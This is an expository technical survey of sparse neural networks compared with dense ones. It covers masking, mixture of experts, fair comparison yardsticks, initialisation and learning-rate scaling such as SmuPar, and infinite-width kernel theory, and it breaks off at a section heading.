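# Sparse neural networks compared with dense ones in training, capacity and generalisation

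## Kinds of sparsity and fair comparisons with dense networks

An artificial neural network is a function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are arranged in matrices and tuned on examples to produce the right outputs. In a dense network, every matrix entry may take any value, and the network uses all of them on every input. A sparse network keeps most of its weights at exactly zero, or uses only a small part of itself on each input. Engineers mainly want sparse networks because they could need less memory and computation. Some researchers want them because a neuron with a handful of connections is easier to understand than one with thousands.

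Most deep learning theory concerns dense networks. How much of it applies to sparse networks depends partly on what is sparse and which dense network a researcher chooses for comparison. In *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"*, a short handbook for people in the field, Liu and Wang (2023) complain that papers often mix results from different set-ups and draw rushed conclusions from them.

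### One layer, made sparse in three ways

A single dense layer computes

$$y = f(Wx).$$

Here $x$ is a list of $n$ incoming numbers, $W$ is a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $f$ is a non-linear function that acts on each entry separately. Each of the $m$ neurons produces one output. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer has $mn$ weights and performs $mn$ multiplications for each input $x$.

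One way to make it sparse is to put a mask on $W$. The mask $M$ is a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as $W$, and the layer becomes

$$y = f((M \odot W)x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Wherever $M$ has a zero, the connection between that input and that neuron is gone. Weight sparsity is the fraction of weights held at zero, and density is one minus that fraction. The number of weights that remain is the number of non-zero parameters, which many papers write as $L_0$. Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Training Theory for Scalable and Efficient Agents*, define the same object as a graph: a sparse network has the same neurons as its dense counterpart and a much smaller subset of the connections. The density can be very low. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers,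 the type of network behind current language models, with only about one weight in a thousand different from zero.

The weights can also stay dense while a rule silences most of the outputs. ReLU already does some of this, since *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes* (2026) notes that ReLU networks naturally have a high proportion of zero outputs. A stricter rule fixes the number of survivors. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026) the layer is

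$$V_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)),$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the result is a sum of exactly $K$ columns of $V_{\text{out}}$. This is activation sparsity. It saves less arithmetic than one might expect, because every neuron has to compute its value before the rule can find the largest ones, and only the multiplication by $V_{\text{out}}$ gets cheaper. The experiments used a small five-layer model trained on children's stories, with layers of 256 to 16,384 neurons. The loss, which measures prediction error, fell steadily as the layers grew wider and also as the share of active neurons rose. At large widths and small $K$, a growing fraction of neurons never fired at all.

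The third kind of sparsity replaces the single matrix with many separate sub-networks, called experts. A small extra component, the router, scores the experts for each token (a word or piece of a word) and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The output is a weighted sum of those experts' outputs. This design is called a mixture of experts, or MoE, and the share of experts used per token is its activation ratio. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) describes the attraction as a separation between the parameters a model has and the parameters it activates for each token. The drawback is that the router's weights, the number of experts and the size of each must also be tuned.

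Whether an MoE counts as a sparse network depends partly on definitions. Gao and colleagues call it "weight-dense" because nearly all its weights are non-zero. Liu and Wang class it with sparse training because only a small part of the model is in use at any moment. The three changes can also be combined. For example, the transformers with one non-zero weight in a thousand also set about three quarters of their activations to zero.

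### Where the zeros sit, and whether they move

An unstructured mask can have zeros anywhere. A structured mask removes weights in groups, such as whole neurons, blocks, or a fixed pattern like 2:4, which allows at most two non-zero weights in every four consecutive weights. Removing whole neurons is a special case because it leaves a smaller dense network, whereas removing scattered weights keeps the width the same and leaves fewer connections. Liu and Wang report that unstructured masks typically keep the highest accuracy at a given sparsity, and suggest treating that accuracy as the ceiling for structured masks, which suit ordinary hardware better.

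A static mask is set before training and stays fixed. A dynamic mask changes during training, as the procedure periodically drops some connections, usually those with the smallest weights, and adds the same number elsewhere. Both can train without ever creating a dense network. Pruning starts with a dense network and removes weights during or after training, so its peak memory use equals that of dense training. Mocanu and colleagues compare the approaches by counting weight updates. If training passes $k$ times over $T$ examples in batches of $b$, a dense network with $E$ connections needs $k(T/b)E$ updates. For a network that stays sparse throughout, $E$ is replaced by its much smaller number of connections. A network that is trained dense to completion, pruned and retrained needs all the dense updates plus those for sparse retraining.

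Pruning weights predates modern deep learning. *Optimal Brain Damage*, which Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla published in 1990, prunes a trained network by estimating how much the loss would rise without each weight. Song Han and colleagues revived pruning in 2015 with a cruder criterion, the size of the weight. *Topological Insights into Sparse Neural Networks* (Liu, Van der Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that repeated pruning and retraining cut the connections of the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 by a factor of 9 to 13 with no loss of accuracy. Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced the sparsely gated mixture-of-experts layer in 2017. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published the lottery ticket paper, which found sparse subnetworks that could match the dense network when trained alone from their original starting weights. Attention then shifted from shrinking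 finished networks towards training sparse ones. Mocanu and colleagues counted one or two preprints a year with "sparse neural networks" in the title or abstract between 2010 and 2017, and 27 in 2020.

### Four yardsticks and a worked example

A layer with 1000 inputs and 1000 neurons has a million possible weights. If 99% of them are held at zero, 10,000 remain, the same number as in a dense layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons. But each neuron in the sparse layer is connected to 10 of the 1000 inputs on average, while each neuron in the small dense layer is connected to all 100. The right dense layer to compare with a sparse one depends on what the comparison holds equal, such as the number of weights or the number of neurons.

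| Held equal | Dense rival | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1000 by 1000, with 1,000,000 weights | The rival has 100 times as many weights |
| Non-zero parameters | 100 by 100, with 10,000 weights | The sparse layer must also store where its weights are |
| Arithmetic operations | 100 by 100, with 10,000 multiplications | Few machines skip zeros for free |
| Running time | Larger than 100 by 100 on most graphics processors | The answer changes with the machine and the software |

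The storage in the second row is significant. Identifying one input out of 1000 takes ten bits, so an unstructured mask adds roughly ten bits to each remaining weight, which may itself take only sixteen.

A plain layer uses each weight once per input, so matching a sparse layer to a dense one by weights or by operations gives the same dense layer. For an MoE, the two methods give different dense layers. Suppose a model has 64 experts with 10,000 weights each and sends every token to one of them. Ignoring the router, a dense layer with the same number of operations has 10,000 weights, while one that uses the same memory has 640,000.

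### How the verdict changes

In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) show this most cleanly. They widened ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, while using a random static mask to hold the number of weights at 11.7 million. Their results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were as follows.

| Network | Width | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy |
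|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 64 | 11.7 | 68.03% |
| Sparse | 181 | 11.7 | 70.66% |
| Dense | 181 | 90.7 | 70.91% |
| Sparse | 256 | 11.7 | 70.53% |
| Dense | 256 | 180.6 | 71.89% |

The sparse network of width 181 scores 2.6 points higher than a dense network with the same number of non-zero parameters, but a quarter of a point lower than a dense network of the same width, which has nearly eight times as many weights. Golubeva and colleagues conclude that width matters more than the number of weights, provided the network can still fit its training data well. At width 256 the sparse network starts to have trouble fitting the data, and its score falls while the dense network's keeps rising.

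Smaller experiments have mostly given similar results. *Pre-Defined Sparse Neural Networks with Hardware Acceleration* (2018) found that large sparse networks generally beat small dense ones with the same number of trainable parameters, but results worsened when density fell to about 4% in a network with 11,500 parameters. In *Random Sparse Lifts* (2025), which used handwritten digits, sparse networks did slightly worse than dense ones of equal width, though their first layer had roughly a hundredth of the parameters. They seemed slightly better at equal parameter counts, but the margin was too small to support a conclusion.

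Most comparisons between sparse and dense networks at equal numbers of operations use sparse networks that choose which part to activate for each input. In a regression test in *A Theoretical View on Sparsely Activated Networks* (2022), a network of this kind reached a lower error with 18,000 operations than a dense network did with 73,000. The method of choosing matters, since a version that picked its units by random hashing did worse than a dense network with the same number of active units.

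A sparse network that beats a dense one with the same number of parameters can lose when the two are matched on running time. Gao and colleagues found that widening their weight-sparse transformers at a fixed number of non-zero weights lowered the loss, in line with the ResNet result. But they estimate that these models need 100 to 1000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability.

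Comparisons also depend on how much training each network gets, which none of the four yardsticks covers. Liu and Wang argue roughly that a large sparse network beats a small dense one with the same number of parameters, because the sparse network performs about as well as the large dense network it came from, while the small dense network performs much worse. The weak point is the premise that the sparse network matches the large dense one. Liu and colleagues found this on small image datasets, where networks with a fixed random mask matched dense networks of the same width once density passed 20%, and networks with a changing mask beat the dense network on CIFAR-10 with 5% of its weights. But dense networks stop improving early on datasets of that size, and Liu and Wang warn against drawing final conclusions from them.

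*Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a fair comparison requires when data is plentiful and a dense model keeps improving with more training. A model trained on 100 million images and then sparsified over another 100 million should be compared with a dense model trained on 200 million. A model trained for 100,000 steps and then pruned to half its weights should be compared with a dense model of half the size, trained for 200,000 steps plus enough extra steps to match the compute used for pruning. Older pruning papers could skip the comparison with a small dense model because a standard image classifier shrunk to a tenth of its size was not competitive. Small dense transformers are strong baselines because transformers scale down well.

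The compute needed to train a sparse model can be counted in two defensible ways. Frantar and colleagues start from a dense model and prune it gradually between 25% and 75% of the way through training. To end at 75% sparsity, the model has to begin at four times its final size. If the hardware gains nothing from zeros, training takes four times as much compute as training a dense model of the final size for the same number of steps. If the hardware exploits every zero as soon as it appears, their formula gives about 2.1 times. A fair comparison gives the dense model that much extra training, and in 2023 Frantar and colleagues considered it unclear whether weight-sparse models could outperform dense ones at all in such a comparison.

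The training recipe can also change which network does better. Tessera, Hooker and Rosman (2021), in *Keep the Gradients Flowing*, matched sparse and dense networks on depth, on the number of non-zero weights in each layer and on the distribution of the starting weights. With plain gradient descent, the sparse networks beat the dense ones only with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, they beat the dense ones without batch normalisation, and adding it removed most of their advantage. It seems unwise to read much into a comparison that tried only one recipe, particularly as most recipes come from work on dense networks.

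### What dense theory offers

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent, or how much data it can memorise. Generalisation is how well a trained network does on examples it has not seen. These are separate questions. Deep networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, as *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes* notes, so capacity alone cannot explain why they do well on new data.

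*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) surveys progress in deep learning theory, nearly all of it for dense networks. The earliest work was on capacity, meaning which functions simple models can represent. Classical statistics then gave generalisation guarantees for simple models, but deep networks generalise better than those guarantees can explain. The sharpest results on training come from the infinite-width limit, the simpler system obtained by letting the number of neurons per layer grow without bound.

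That limit comes in two versions. If the starting weights shrink like one over the square root of the width, which is the usual rule, each weight barely moves during training. The output still changes a great deal, because a vast number of tiny changes add up. Training then behaves like linear regression, and a fixed function of two inputs governs it, the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0),$$

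where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights. The kernel measures how far a training step on $x'$ shifts the output on $x$. Theorists can predict test error accurately in this regime. However, the network's internal features stay almost fixed, which real networks' features do not, and so the theory often overestimates how much data a network needs. Shrinking the final layer faster, like one over the width, forces the weights to move more and lets features develop even at infinite width. The second version also underlies hyperparameter transfer, in which settings such as the learning rate, tuned on a small model, stay close to optimal on a large one.

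A scaling law is a fitted formula rather than a theorem. For dense transformers it usually has the form

$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta} + c,$$

where $L$ is the loss on held-out data, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training data, and the fit supplies the other constants. The opening term shrinks as the model grows, the next one shrinks as the data grows, and $c$ is the error that no model can remove. Frantar and colleagues note that the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are usually stable for a given task, while the coefficients $A$ and $B$ shift with changes as small as a different optimiser.

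In 2021 Mocanu and colleagues judged that one cannot derive the effect of sparsity directly from a network's dense counterpart. One reason is that a sparse layer can be widened in more than one way. A dense square layer with $n$ neurons and $n$ inputs has $n^2$ weights, so there is only one way to send $n$ to infinity. Suppose the 99% sparse layer in the worked example is widened from 1000 neurons to 10,000. At constant sparsity, each neuron goes from 10 connections to 100, and the number keeps growing with width. At a constant 10 connections per neuron, sparsity has to rise to 99.9%. These are different limits, and there is no reason to expect them to behave alike. Mixture-of-experts layers can be scaled in still more ways, through the number of experts, their size and the activation ratio. Simon and colleagues list the interplay between such limits among the things theory has yet to clarify.

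## Initialisation and learning rates for sparse weights

Training a network requires choosing the size of its random starting weights and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves them. The standard choices suit dense networks, but masking some of the weights makes both too small because each neuron then adds up fewer terms. In *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024) calculated how much too small they are, and most of the algebra below follows theirs.

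### How a mask weakens the signal

Take a layer with $d$ inputs and a random static mask of density $\rho$. Each neuron keeps about $d\rho$ connections, and before the non-linearity its output is

$$y_i = \sum_{j\ \text{connected to}\ i} W_{ij}x_j.$$

The starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the output averages zero, and its variance is the sum of the variances of the terms:

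$$\mathrm{Var}(y_i) = d\,\rho\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

A dense layer with $d$ inputs usually has weight variance $\sigma^2 = 1/d$, or $2/d$ with ReLU, because ReLU discards half the signal. This keeps the output at the same scale as the input. Applying a mask of density $\rho$ without changing $\sigma^2$ multiplies the output variance by $\rho$. At a density of 1/128, a single layer reduces the variance 128-fold and the typical size of an output by a factor of $\sqrt{128}$, about 11.

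Training also sends an error signal backwards through the same weights, from the output to the input. Each input feeds about $d_{\text{out}}\rho$ neurons, where $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of neurons in the layer, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right) = d_{\text{out}}\,\rho\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right).$$

The backward signal shrinks by the same factor as the forward signal, assuming the error signal is independent of the weights. Dey and colleagues accept this assumption as a simplification.

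The effect of a training step obeys a different law. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, however small its gradient. The resulting change in a neuron's output is

$$\Delta y_i = \sum_{j\ \text{connected to}\ i} \Delta W_{ij}\,x_j \approx \eta\, d\,\rho\, c,$$

where $c$ is the average product of an input and the normalised step of its weight. These terms do not cancel, because Adam computed each weight's step from the inputs that the weight receives. Their sum therefore grows in proportion to the number of terms, while a sum of random terms grows only with the square root. At a density of 1/128, a step with the dense learning rate moves the output 128 times less than it would in a dense layer.

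### Three layers without normalisation

The shrinkage compounds with depth. Suppose a network has three layers of 1024 neurons, with no non-linearity or rescaling of the signal between layers. The weights start with variance 1/1024, and a density of 1/128 leaves each neuron eight connections.

| Variance of the signal | Dense | Sparse, weight variance 1/1024 | Sparse, weight variance 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
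| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1/128 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1/16,384 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1/2,097,152 | 1 |

With the dense starting weights, a typical output of the sparse network is about 0.0007 instead of 1. The gradient of a weight is the signal entering it multiplied by the error signal at its output. For a weight in the bottom layer, the error signal has crossed two sparse layers. For a weight in the top layer, the input signal has crossed two, and in the middle layer each signal has crossed one. If both networks have the same error at the output, every weight in the sparse network therefore gets a gradient 128 times smaller than in the dense one. The sparse network also has 128 times fewer weights, so the sum of its squared gradients, which sets how fast the loss falls under plain gradient descent, is about two million times smaller.

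### Repairing the first step

The obvious fix is to divide the starting variance by the density, as in the last column of the table. Zhuang Liu and colleagues did this in 2019 with one factor per layer. Neurons under an unstructured mask have different numbers of connections, so Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, gave each neuron its own variance, two divided by its number of incoming connections. They also tracked gradient flow, the sum of squared gradients from the example above. Sparse networks initialised as if they were dense began on a plateau and started learning only after about 1000 steps in LeNet5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and 5000 in VGG-16. The paper reports the following test accuracies.

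| Network | Sparsity | Dense starting weights | Corrected per layer | Corrected per neuron | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 95% | 62.99% | 96.64% | 97.70% | 99.21% |
| LeNet5 | 98% | 11.35% | 56.51% | 90.00% | 99.21% |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 51.81% | 62.71% | 62.52% | 69.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 70.58% | 70.72% | 70.63% | 76.75% |

A classifier can reach 11.35% accuracy by predicting the same digit every time. The per-neuron correction matters most at 98% sparsity, where some neurons have far fewer connections than others. It does not help ResNet-50, whose batch normalisation and skip connections (paths that carry a signal around a layer unchanged) already preserve the signal. Sparse ResNet-50 still scores six points below the dense version, so something other than weak starting weights is limiting it. Evci and colleagues found that gradient flow stayed poor later in training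 even with batch normalisation. But winning tickets also had poor gradient flow and still trained well, so gradient flow cannot be the whole explanation.

A corrected variance keeps the signal's average strength, but some directions can still grow while others shrink, and over many layers the differences multiply. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, captures this:

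$$J = \prod_{l} D^l W^l.$$

$D^l$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the non-linearity in layer $l$. The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which the network stretches different directions. A network has dynamical isometry when all of them are close to 1. Linear layers achieve this exactly if each weight matrix is orthogonal ($W^\top W = I$). Lee, Ajanthan and colleagues (2019), in *A Signal Propagation Perspective for Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, found that pruning an untrained network can destroy this property. They adjusted the surviving weights to bring $(M \odot W)^\top(M \odot W)$ as close as possible to the identity. This adjustment needs no training data, and the sparse networks trained significantly better after it. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that pruning a trained network does similar damage, and describes pruning as a poor initialisation for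 retraining.

Lee and colleagues could only approximate orthogonality, but *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger* (Nowak, Gniecki and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for constructing sparse matrices that are exactly orthogonal. The method starts from the identity matrix and repeatedly multiplies it by random rotations, each of which mixes only two coordinates. Each rotation preserves orthogonality and tends to fill in some zeros, and the procedure stops once the matrix reaches the target density. Nowak and colleagues used these starting weights to train highly sparse 1000-layer networks without normalisation or skip connections. ReLU networks without skip connections cannot reach dynamical isometry, even when dense.

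All of these methods set the weights before the first step. The expression for a step's effect, $\eta d\rho c$, does not contain $\sigma$, so no choice of starting variance can restore the size of later updates. As these updates accumulate, they matter more to what the layer computes. Dey and colleagues note that gradient flow also does not capture part of this problem, because it is measured before the optimiser has processed the gradients.

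### Keeping every step the same size

Greg Yang and Edward Hu had already solved a related problem for dense networks, where activations grow during training as the network gets wider. Their solution, maximal update parameterisation (muP), is the version of the infinite-width limit in which features develop. It requires three quantities to keep the same typical size at any width:

- the outputs of each layer
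- the gradients that reach each layer's inputs
- the change in a layer's outputs caused by one weight update

These conditions are what make hyperparameter transfer from narrow to wide networks possible.

Dey and colleagues, who work for the chip company Cerebras, imposed the same three conditions as density changes. They call the result sparse maximal update parameterisation (SmuPar). Let $m_d$ be the width of the new network divided by that of the tuned one, and $m_\rho$ the same ratio for density. The settings for hidden layers under Adam are then:

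| | Standard | muP | SmuPar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2/m_d$ | $\sigma^2/(m_d m_\rho)$ |
| Learning rate | $\eta$ | $\eta/m_d$ | $\eta/(m_d m_\rho)$ |

The product $m_d m_\rho$ in the formulas above is the ratio of connections per neuron in the two networks. For example, a neuron has 256 connections in a dense network of width 256 but only 16 in a network of width 2048 at density 1/128, so SmuPar raises both the starting variance and the learning rate 16-fold. No correction is needed if a network widens while each neuron keeps the same number of connections. When Dey and colleagues tested this case, the best learning rate under the standard settings stayed between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-6}$. The derivation relies on averages over many connections, and they warn that it may become less accurate when neurons have very few.

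The tests of SmuPar used transformers trained on text, with random static masks on the attention and feedforward weights and dense embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors). Under SmuPar, the best learning rate stayed near $2^{-6}$ at every sparsity. Under the standard settings, it rose somewhat unpredictably with sparsity, and under muP it shifted more abruptly. Correcting only the starting variance, or only the learning rate, did not keep the best settings stable.

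In their largest test, Dey and colleagues tried 350 random combinations of settings on a dense model with 39 million parameters, then used the best one for models with 610 million parameters, at sparsities up to 99.2%. At 99.2%, the loss with SmuPar was 11.9% lower than with the standard settings and 1.9% lower than with muP. The average score on five language tasks was above 40% with SmuPar and 34% with the standard settings, compared with 30% for random guessing.

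The 11.9% lead over the standard settings overstates the effect of the density correction, because those settings also lack muP's width corrections, which help dense networks too. The density correction accounts for the 1.9%. Dey and colleagues attribute the widening gaps mostly to learning rates becoming more poorly tuned. In a smaller experiment, they used the best learning rate for each method at each sparsity, and SmuPar's average lead over the standard settings fell to 0.8%. SmuPar's main benefit may therefore be that it avoids this search, which is slow when a single run takes more than nine days on one graphics processor.

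Similar corrections have appeared for other kinds of sparsity. *Compute Better Spent* (2024) extends muP to layers built from structured matrices. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) covers networks that skip whole layers at random during training. Scaling up the surviving layers by one over the fraction kept left the best learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) roughly constant in a model with 271 million parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that a lower activation ratio lowers the best learning rate.

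### Masks that depend on the weights

SmuPar's derivation assumes a random mask, and the method stops working when the mask depends on the weights. Dey and colleagues tested it with RigL, a dynamic masking method that drops the smallest weights, and with gradual magnitude pruning, which removes small weights from a dense network as it trains. The best learning rate changed with sparsity under all three parameterisations. Sparser networks still needed higher rates with the standard parameterisation and muP, but they needed lower rates with SmuPar, which overcorrected.

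Dey and colleagues explain this by the size of the surviving weights. A rule that keeps large weights preserves more of the signal than a random mask. For normally distributed weights, the 1/128 that are largest in magnitude carry about 7% of the sum of squared weights, while a random 1/128 carries 0.8%. The signal's variance then falls about 14-fold instead of 128-fold, so multiplying the weight variance by 128 makes the signal's variance roughly nine times too large. This arithmetic applies to a single round of pruning from a dense layer. RigL starts from a random mask, so the mismatch has to build up during training.

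### Two rules for the learning rate

Gao and colleagues used a gentler rule for their weight-sparse transformers. Their models start dense, and the number of non-zero weights $L_0$ falls to its target over the first half of training. After every step, only the largest weights in each matrix are kept. As $L_0$ falls, they multiply the learning rate by $1/\sqrt{L_0}$. For a model that ends with one non-zero weight in a thousand, this raises the rate about 32-fold, whereas SmuPar's inverse density would raise it 1000-fold. Gao and colleagues found that starting dense helped only with this factor. They compared it with a schedule that lacked it, which is good evidence for raising the rate but weak evidence for the square root in particular.

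Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the rules do different things. Gao and colleagues searched for the best base rate in every experiment, so their factor only sets how much the rate rises within a run. SmuPar predicts how the best rate differs between networks.

The size of the weights may explain more of the difference between the two learning-rate rules. SmuPar multiplies the learning rate by $1/\rho$ and the typical starting weight by $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, so the rate relative to the weights rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. Gao and colleagues do not enlarge the surviving weights, and their models rescale the signal before each block. If what matters is how much a step changes a layer's output relative to its current size, the two rules agree for a random mask. Choosing weights by size complicates this because the survivors are larger than average. For normally distributed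 weights at a density of 1/1000, the same calculation gives a learning-rate factor of about 110, which lies between the two rules. These are only calculations, and testing them would require training the same model with both exponents.

Differences in the optimiser seem a less likely cause. Gao and colleagues add an unusually large constant, 0.1, to Adam's denominator, which makes it behave more like plain gradient descent when gradients are small. But Dey and colleagues derive an inverse-density rule for plain gradient descent as well.

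Two papers from 2026, by overlapping teams, also chose different exponents. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1.92 billion parameters, counting the zeros, with dynamic masks that regrow connections at random. The best dense learning rate was $2^{-11}$. The best rate was four times higher at 75% sparsity and eight times higher at 87.5%, as inverse density predicts. They tried only three rates at each sparsity, all within a factor of 1.2 of the best, so they did not test the rates that a square-root rule would give. Still, results got worse on both sides of the best rate, which favours inverse density. This also suggests that dropping small weights is not enough to make the inverse-density rule fail.

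Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, used $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ with the same kind of mask. They identified a problem that a higher learning rate can aggravate. A regrown weight has no gradient history, and with the usual settings Adam's first step for it is about 3.2 times the learning rate. The loss jumps after each change of mask. Xiao and colleagues fixed this by restarting Adam's step count for regrown weights and raising their learning rate gradually over ten steps. In a model with 350 million parameters at 10% density, they measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

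| Training recipe | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain Adam | 28.98 |
| Higher learning rate only | 28.20 |
| Gradual start for regrown weights only | 27.67 |
| Both | 25.85 |

They did not test inverse density, so the result shows that a higher learning rate helps but not how much higher it should be. Gao and colleagues keep Adam's running averages for all weights, including those at zero, so missing history cannot explain the square-root scaling in their models.

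### Older comparisons with dense networks

Most studies of sparse training have reused the dense network's settings. Dey and colleagues list fourteen examples with static masks, including the ResNet-18 experiments of Golubeva and colleagues and the work of Tessera and colleagues. These studies probably trained their sparse networks with learning rates that were too low, by a wider margin at higher sparsity. Their results may therefore understate how well sparse networks can perform.

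How much they understate it depends on the study. The 0.8% gap suggests that a study which searched for the best learning rate at each sparsity understated it only slightly. Judging by ResNet-50, the choice of starting weights probably matters little in networks with batch normalisation and skip connections. Better settings can also help dense networks. When Dey and colleagues widened a model with 111 million parameters while holding the number of non-zero weights roughly constant, muP's corrections significantly improved the dense baseline. With SmuPar, the version at 87.5% sparsity reached almost the same loss as that baseline but needed twice as many training operations, because widening a transformer also enlarges parts that the mask does not cover.

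## Infinitely wide sparse networks

Theorists use the infinite-width limit to study how fast a sparse network learns and which function it ends up with. Corrected starting weights and learning rates keep the network's signals at a sensible size, but they do not determine either of these.

### The dense case

In a dense network with random starting weights, each neuron adds up a great many independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, the sum follows a normal distribution. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ the two sums are jointly normal, and without bias terms their covariance passes from layer to layer by the rule

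$$K^{(\ell)}(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(u)f(v)\big], \qquad (u,v)\sim\mathcal{N}\big(0,K^{(\ell-1)}\big),$$

where $f$ is the non-linearity and $\sigma_w^2$ sets the size of the weights. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal is called a Gaussian process. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that random networks with one hidden layer converge to one, and Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to deep networks. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, gave a new proof for fixed depth and fixed input and output sizes.

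The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes training. Let $\Theta$ be the matrix of its values on all pairs of training inputs. If the network is wide enough that $\Theta$ stays fixed, then under gradient descent on squared error with learning rate $\eta$, the outputs $f_t$ approach the labels $y$ as

$$f_t - y = e^{-\eta\Theta t}\,(f_0 - y).$$

The error splits into components along the eigenvectors of $\Theta$, and the component with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ shrinks like $e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}$. At $\eta t = 5$, a component with eigenvalue 1 has shrunk by more than 99%, while one with eigenvalue 0.01 has shrunk by about 5%. If the network's initial outputs are zero, its final prediction for a new input $x$ is $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y$, where $X$ is the set of training inputs. Multiplying the kernel by a constant changes the speed of training but not this prediction, because the constant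 cancels.

### Random masks

Masks and other constraints make the entries of a weight matrix depend on one another, whereas the classical proofs assume independence. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2023), in *Beyond IID Weights*, proved that the Gaussian-process limit still holds if the dependence is weak enough and if shuffling the rows or columns leaves the distribution of the matrix unchanged. Low-rank matrices (products of two thinner matrices) meet these conditions if the rank grows in proportion to the width. Block-sparse matrices with randomly shuffled rows and columns also meet them. In simulations of a seven-layer network with about a fifth of its weights present, the neurons' summed inputs were already close to the predicted normal distribution at width 30, where each neuron has six connections. Signals pass through such a network as they would through a dense one with a smaller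 weight variance.

Yang and Wang (2022), in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Randomly Pruned Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to training. They took a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers and kept each weight outside the input layer with probability $\alpha$, which is the density. As the layers grow, the kernel tends to

$$\Theta_{\text{pruned}} = \alpha^L\,\Theta_{\text{dense}}.$$

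Pruning a weight matrix multiplies the variance of the signals it passes forwards and backwards by $\alpha$, and leaves only a fraction $\alpha$ of its weights to contribute gradients. Together these effects give one factor of $\alpha$ per pruned matrix. They also shrank the gradients in the earlier three-layer example.

Multiplying the mask by $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ removes the factor. This scales the initial weights by $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and, under plain gradient descent, every later update by $1/\alpha$, which are the two corrections SmuPar makes. An infinitely wide, randomly pruned network then trains exactly like the dense one.

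The kernel of a finite pruned network only approximates its infinite-width limit. Yang and Wang proved that, for small $\epsilon$, the error is at most about $\epsilon$ if the width is at least of order $L^6/(\alpha\epsilon^4)$, ignoring logarithms. Halving the density $\alpha$ therefore doubles the width the bound requires. A dense layer of width $d$ has $d^2$ weights, while a sparse layer with the same guarantee has width $d/\alpha$ and $d^2/\alpha$ non-zero weights. By this bound, a dense network is nearer to its limit than a sparse one with the same number of non-zero weights, though the bound may be loose.

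Yang and Wang also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The accuracy gap between randomly pruned and full networks narrowed as they widened the network, and at width 128 it was under one point at 86.6% sparsity. This is only weak support for the theory, because such networks learn features, which the theory excludes.

The density can also fall as the network widens. Muça Cirone, Hamdan and Salvi (2024), in *Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks*, proved both limits for random masks of density $p_N$ at width $N$, provided the number of connections per neuron, $Np_N$, grows without bound. The mean squared distance between the kernel and its limit is at most of order $1/(Np_N)$. A network of width 10,000 and density 0.1% has ten connections per neuron, so its bound is about the same as that of a dense network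 of width ten. Their proof covers only polynomial non-linearities, though they expect it to extend to ReLU.

### Choosing a pattern by its kernel

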